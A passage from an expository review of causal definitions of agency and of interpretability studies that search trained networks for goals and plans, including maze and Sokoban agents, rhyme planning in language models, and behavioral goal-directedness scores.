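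MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only if some variables are labeled as mechanisms, even though the same causal model can be written without those labels. They acknowledge that MEG's main drawback is that its results may not hold outside the situations in which it was measured. A system could score highly and still fail to adapt when its actions have new effects, like the frozen network with rewired buttons.

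### Abstraction when the rules can change

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, combine mechanism variables with causal abstraction. They want to know when a group of agents acts as a single agent, but their framework also applies to the parts of one system. A high-level model is a **mechanized abstraction** of a low-level model if

$$P_{\mathcal{L};\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{\mathcal{H};\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

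for every change of mechanisms y that the alignment covers. V and V* are the ordinary variables of the low-level and high-level models. On the left, you change some low-level mechanisms, let the others adapt until they are all consistent with one another, and translate the resulting behavior. On the right, you translate the change and let the high-level mechanisms adapt to it. If several outcomes are stable, the two models must agree on the whole set. The definition compares distributions of behavior after everything has settled, so it doesn't cover single cases or the learning process itself.

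In this framework, a mechanism variable is an agent if its policy maximizes the expected value of some utility function for every setting of the other mechanisms. This definition makes everything an agent. If a rock's utility is always 0, for example, every policy maximizes it, including lying still. Because this description fits any behavior, it doesn't help predict what the rock will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a **non-trivial agent** as an agent that behaves differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse on the ice meets this definition, but the rock doesn't, because it lies still under every setting.

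The extra condition excludes things that never adapt, but it still allows a constant utility. For example, a river takes a new course when someone builds a dam. If its utility is always 0, every course is optimal, so the river counts as a non-trivial agent because its course changed. To exclude the river, you'd have to require a utility function that predicts how the system will change.

### A goal that neither part has

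Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility depends on how close that prediction is to the actual reward. The actor therefore maximizes predicted reward even when the prediction is wrong, and the critic does equally well by correctly predicting a low reward or a high one, so neither maximizes actual reward.

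Suppose the actor can press a switch or wait. A light comes on 70% of the time if the actor presses and 20% of the time if it waits. At first, a reward follows 90% of the time when the light is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Later, someone reverses the two reward probabilities.

| Situation | Predicted reward for pressing | Predicted reward for waiting | Action | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
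| Original rewards | 0.66 | 0.26 | press | 0.66 |
| Reversed, critic relearns | 0.34 | 0.74 | wait | 0.74 |
| Reversed, critic frozen | 0.66 | 0.26 | press | 0.34 |

As long as the critic keeps learning, the system picks the action with the higher expected reward, so a high-level model with a single reward-maximizing agent predicts its behavior correctly. Kenton and colleagues had suggested such a model because, if you model only the critic as an agent, a standard analysis of incentives wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world (here, the light). Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid mechanized abstraction.

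The alignment pairs the high-level agent with the actor alone and leaves the critic unmapped. Together, the actor and critic adapt to get more reward, but if the critic is frozen, the actor doesn't respond to the reward. The high-level model then predicts that the actor will wait, but the actor presses.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions. Maximizing the critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because mistakes about an action the actor never takes don't lower that utility. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, and the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for waiting but predicts only 0.10 for pressing, which is too low. The actor waits, and neither part can raise its own utility by changing alone. The system gets 0.26 when pressing would give it 0.66, so it doesn't maximize reward.

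Conversely, agents that share a goal may not form a single agent. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on 0, they can stay there because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the single-agent model is valid.

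### When can a new agent appear at the high level?

Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 aims to rule out agency that exists only in the high-level model. They call a mechanism independent if it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. The proposition concerns a strong mechanized abstraction, in which every setting of a high-level mechanism has a low-level counterpart. It states that a high-level variable isn't a non-trivial agent if it meets two conditions:

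- Translating the variable's inputs from the low level to the high level loses no information.
- All the low-level variables it stands for have independent mechanisms.

The proof compares any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms and reproduces each at the low level. The mechanisms behind the variable are the same in both, so the corresponding low-level variables should respond to their inputs in the same way. Since translating the inputs loses no information, the high-level variable also responds in the same way. It therefore never adapts to changes in the other mechanisms, so it can't be a non-trivial agent.

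The proposition is false as stated, because a high-level variable can have fewer inputs than the units it stands for. It therefore does not settle the question even for a frozen network, where every mechanism is a fixed function.

Suppose a frozen network reads which side the cheese is on and goes there. In one world the cheese is always on the left, and in another it is always on the right. The high-level model has only two variables, the network's move and whether it gets the cheese. The cheese's position becomes part of the mechanism that determines whether a move gets the cheese.

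| | Cheese always on the left | Cheese always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level policy | go where the cheese is | go where the cheese is |
| High-level policy | go left | go right |

The high-level policy adapts to the world and is optimal in each one, so the high-level move is a non-trivial agent. Yet both conditions hold, because the high-level move has no inputs whose translation could lose information, and the network's weights don't depend on anything. The abstraction is also strong, because you can put the cheese on either side and force the network to make either move. The proof doesn't account for the network's move depending on the cheese's position, which isn't an input to the high-level move.

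The proof works if we also assume that the low-level variables corresponding to the high-level variable receive inputs only from each other and from the low-level variables corresponding to its high-level inputs. The first group must also not affect the second.

With this repair, the proposition implies that a frozen network can't become a non-trivial agent in a high-level model that keeps all of its inputs distinct. This guarantee is narrow because most useful abstractions merge or drop inputs, which can make an ordinary response to an input look like a change of policy. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a fixed algorithm that compares possible actions and picks the best one. Whether a network contains a variable for a goal is a separate question, which researchers study by searching its activations.

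If the low-level model includes the training process, the policy depends on the rewards and on how the environment responds to actions. Its mechanism is no longer independent, so the proposition doesn't apply. But that doesn't prove the system is an agent. To find out, you'd have to retrain the network under different rules and check whether the new policy serves the same goal. Even if it did, the result would apply only to the network together with its training, because a frozen copy keeps its old policy after the world changes, even if that policy now works against the goal.

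### Treating countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their framework on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution in their own country but suffer from the world's total, and their preferences differ. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, makes some citizens less keen on pollution. In the high-level model, each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's.

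A neural network was trained on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. The high-level model's predictions were then tested on 500 new interventions and compared with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention.

| Voting method | Model's error | Baseline error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
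| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so the high-level model is known to be exact and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median vote has no such guarantee, so its result is more interesting. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The model's inputs don't identify that citizen, so its large error may only mean that the outcome is hard to predict.

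These numbers are weak evidence that the countries behave like agents. In the high-level model, country c pollutes the amount

$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c Q$$

where Q is the world's total pollution, $\alpha_c$ measures the country's taste for pollution, and $\delta_c$ measures its concern about the total. Jørgensen and colleagues estimate or set $\delta_c$ separately, and the neural network then chooses $\alpha_c$ for each country. But any pollution levels whatsoever fit this equation if $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$. The neural network also sees the interventions on all 1,000 citizens when it sets each country's preferences. It can therefore learn to predict pollution directly and express its predictions as preferences, much as an unrestricted alignment map can do an algorithm's work.

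A stricter test would let each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country responds when other countries change, and treating the country as an agent makes a difference to that prediction.

### Does agency depend on who is looking?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until someone chooses a frame. The frame specifies the boundary between the system and its environment, what counts as the source of the system's actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. The paper treats these choices as arbitrary. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

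Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. In one of their examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, their method identifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the goal. If you leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If you leave out the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal. They see no contradiction, because each answer is reasonable for the variables included.

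Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. They conclude this partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. They also argue that two mice that respond to each other create loops that a model of a single agent can't represent. The loops are less of a problem for Jørgensen and colleagues, whose mechanism variables can depend on each other, although finding the stable outcomes may still take too much computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats the precise definition of goals as an open problem.

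Even if the choice of frame is arbitrary, a frame's predictions can be wrong. If bread replaces the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese will behave differently from one that is hungry. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat will turn up the heating, while a broken one will do nothing. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose between frames by their predictive power. This won't always work, because two frames may make the same predictions.

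A language model with frozen weights can be described as keeping its policy or as adapting it, and both descriptions predict the same actions. Suppose its prompt records earlier rounds in which pressing the left button moved it right, and it now presses the other button. If its policy is the function from whole prompts to actions, the policy hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues show how to simplify a model of repeated choices by leaving out the earlier rounds, which turns their influence into an arrow from the environment's mechanism to the policy. In the simplified model, the policy has adapted to the rewired buttons. But the language model can adapt only to changes that show up in its prompt, so anyone who calls it an agent needs to specify which changes it would adapt to.

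## Have goals and plans been found as variables inside trained networks?

Even if a frozen network never changes its policy, it can contain a variable for a goal, such as the square it is moving toward, or a plan, such as the moves that lead there. Researchers have looked for these variables in game-playing networks and language models, then changed them to see what the network does next.

A small high-level model of goal pursuit has a target, a map of the obstacles, a plan that depends on both, and a next action that depends on the plan. Unlike a model of habit, it predicts that moving the target will change the whole route, including detours that the old route didn't need, and that blocking the route will change the plan but not the target. An intervention that changes only the next action tests neither prediction, because it may have found only a variable for that action.

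### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that takes a picture of a maze and outputs the next move. In training, the network was rewarded for reaching cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

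Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a run on another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

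This is an interchange intervention, and the 40% is the share of moves that changed. Interchange intervention accuracy would instead be the share of moves that matched what the network does when the cheese really is in the new place. Some moves shouldn't have changed, since the same path can lead to both the old and new locations.

In another experiment, they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by averaging the probability of each move on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

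Editing these channels changed the network's whole route through the maze, as moving a target should, although it was hard to steer the network to squares far from the path to the top-right corner. But the channels represent where the cheese is, and a network that avoided cheese would also need to represent that. The cheese is a goal because of how later layers use its location.

Changing a variable that sets which goal a network pursues should be able to either strengthen or weaken its pursuit of that goal. Mini and colleagues' candidates each worked in only one direction. They computed the difference between activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the network seek cheese less, but adding it didn't make the network seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network seek the corner more, but subtracting it didn't make the network seek the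 corner less.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do.

The researchers proposed two variables for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". Across the whole board, the values form a plan. Linear probes read both variables much more accurately from the agent's activations than from the board itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

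To test the intervention, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in some levels and for a box in others.

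| Layer | Long walk | Long walk, random vectors | Long push | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

I think this is the best evidence so far that a network uses a plan. The "never" vectors stayed in place throughout, but the direction vector was removed once the agent had taken the first step of the long walk or made the first push. The agent then had to find the rest of the route and get every box onto a target. But random vectors of similar size also worked nearly a third of the time in most conditions, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

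In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could read the plans of a separately trained agent with the same design without using probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 showed where the agent or a box would move, and in which direction. Erasing the information these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing this information from a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3%.

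They also measured how often editing a group of channels could redirect the agent's next move. The score was 86.3% for the channels that track boxes and 53.2% for those that track the agent, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probes. Channels that hold only the next action scored highest, at 99.7%, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of planning.

Their account of how the agent builds a plan is more informative, because it comes from the weights and so isn't tied to particular levels:

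1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by starting short path segments next to them.
2. Other weights lengthen the segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it.
4. Where two segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account directly. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they multiplied the lengthening weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of weights in four more agents trained from different random starts.

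Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The evidence that it searches is strong, but what the search optimizes is less clear. The training reward includes a small penalty for every step, yet the path channels don't represent a path's length. Short paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A high-level model that compares lengths and picks the shortest path would match the agent's behavior on ordinary levels but not in that case.

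### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writing a rhyming couplet has the goal of ending the second line with a word that rhymes with the first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When researchers suppressed those features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time.

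The words before the rhyme changed too, so the effect wasn't limited to one output. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into forward planning, which represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. They point out that the evidence from Haiku is a few persuasive examples that outsiders can't check because the model is closed.

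They therefore ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines with the same rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token. Models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

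To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyme word, then had each model complete the second line from its remaining words. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. This suggests that the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, although topic could explain part of the result. If the first line ends in "night", both lines are likely to be about the night, which makes "light" a likely ending even without a plan.

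Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models, but this conclusion depends heavily on where they intervened. For each model, they chose the layer and position that worked best, and the position was often the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is like changing the word itself. The model could produce the new rhyme without planning, by using those activations only at the end of the second line.

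Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by testing the rhyme word and the line break one at a time in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better at the line break than one token later. They then copied in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the line break's activations at layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63% of samples, while copying the rhyme word's activations had much less effect from around layer 30. In all the other models, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, copying the line break's activations had almost no effect, so those models didn't use the rhyme information that a probe could find there.

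The 63% is a rough estimate from five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Gemma may therefore only be copying the required sound to the line break. Their test scored only the final rhyme, so it can't show whether Gemma uses that copy to choose the words leading up to it.

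*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports similarly modest planning. Some models represent an upcoming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a", and removing that representation changes the output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights OpenAI model. The model received a grid as text and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. A small neural network probe recovered a coarse map from the model's activations and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. A linear probe did much worse.

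On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the map the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model acts on its own internal map of the grid. However, 86.9% of its moves were optimal for the real grid, so the decoded map predicted its moves less well. The decoded map did better when the researchers counted as optimal any move that suited one of several likely positions, but counting more moves as optimal would raise the score of any map.

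Probes could also decode upcoming moves, though not very far ahead. After the model had finished reasoning, a probe correctly predicted its next move 66.5% of the time. Before the model started reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Attempts to change the model's moves by changing the goal's position in its activations mostly failed. Replacing activations in one layer with those from another run, at the tokens where the probes had worked, had no effect on the moves. Replacing them in every layer did change the moves, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the last token before the answer. Neither result locates a goal, because replacing activations at the grid tokens is much like editing the grid in the prompt, and replacing them at the last token copies over the other run's answer. Arghal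 and colleagues say that the causal link remains an open problem.

Directions that predict what a model will do may still be better targets for steering than directions that describe what it has just done. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) finds that reasoning models represent the two separately, and that the usual way of building steering vectors picks up what the model has just done.

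### How near the studies come to a tested model

| Network | What researchers changed | Success | What changed in the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network (Mini and colleagues) | Apparent location of the cheese | 40% of moves at the fork changed | Often the whole route |
| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Planned directions on a few squares | 56% to 99% | The whole solution |
| Sokoban agent (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Channels for planned moves | 53% for the agent, 86% for boxes | The next move |
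| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned rhyme word | 70% | The rhyme and the words before it |
| 23 open models (Maar and colleagues) | Rhyme, at one token | About the normal rhyming rate | The rhyme and the words before it |
| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Rhyme, at the line break | 63% | The rhyme, the only thing scored |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Arghal and colleagues) | Position of the goal or the agent, in one layer | No effect | Nothing |

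None of these studies wrote down a planning algorithm and compared it with the network after each swap. Bush and colleagues came closest, since they specified the route in advance and scored the whole solution, but they changed only the plan, not the targets. The maze study moved the target, but it mostly counted how often behavior changed rather than how often the change was predicted correctly.

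A fuller test could use two Sokoban levels with the same walls and boxes but different targets. Researchers would transfer the activations that represent the targets from one level to the other and use a planning algorithm to predict the complete solution. The high-level model would pass if the agent pushed the boxes to the transferred targets, on levels that nobody had designed for the test. Adding a wall to the route would then test whether the plan changes while the targets stay the same.

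### Is the goal inside the network at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such searches can succeed in general, partly because different networks can pursue the same goal by completely different means, so what a probe learns from some networks may not apply to others. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then used another classifier to predict each network's task from its weights, and it did no better than chance.

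This experiment is weak evidence against the studies above, which examined activations rather than raw weights. The weights of two networks can look unrelated even when both compute the same function. Running the networks on a few inputs and comparing their answers would probably have been enough to tell the tasks apart. Sorting points into two classes is also hardly a goal in the sense of the maze or Sokoban, where a network has to choose a series of actions. Researchers can still find a variable in one network when other networks differ from it, and in Sokoban the same kinds of channels appeared in all five agents.

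Their other, better argument is about a hypothetical mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse stands for cheese, but it reliably gets cheese in a world where only cheese is yellow. Cheese is therefore its goal partly because of a fact about the environment. The maze network is a real example. In training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" led to the same place, and only tests in new mazes showed that the network had learned some of each.

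I take this as a reason to include the environment in the causal model and to keep looking inside the network. The activations can show that the mouse tracks yellow things. Whether "seeks cheese" is a good high-level description depends on what else in the mouse's environment is yellow, and you can test that description by adding a yellow ball.

A system might also reach a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose neurons tracked the animals' progress through a task rather than a particular destination. If a network worked this way, a search for the target inside it would find nothing, even if the network reliably reached that target. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing how systems behave in realistic simulations instead of searching for goals inside them.

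### Testing what a model does

Behavioral tests avoid the question of what is inside. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal it has been given:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

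In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. The researchers estimate measuring skill from a separate task in which the model only has to measure one block. A model that measures poorly can therefore still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows, which it couldn't do if the score compared it with a perfect player.

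In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Most scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after one measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

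The maze and Sokoban studies can identify which activations steer a network, but not how hard it works toward its goal. The behavioral score measures that effort, but only for the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing the tower weakly, or pursuing both the tower and a quick finish. The score is the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require intervening on whatever inside the model represents finishing quickly.
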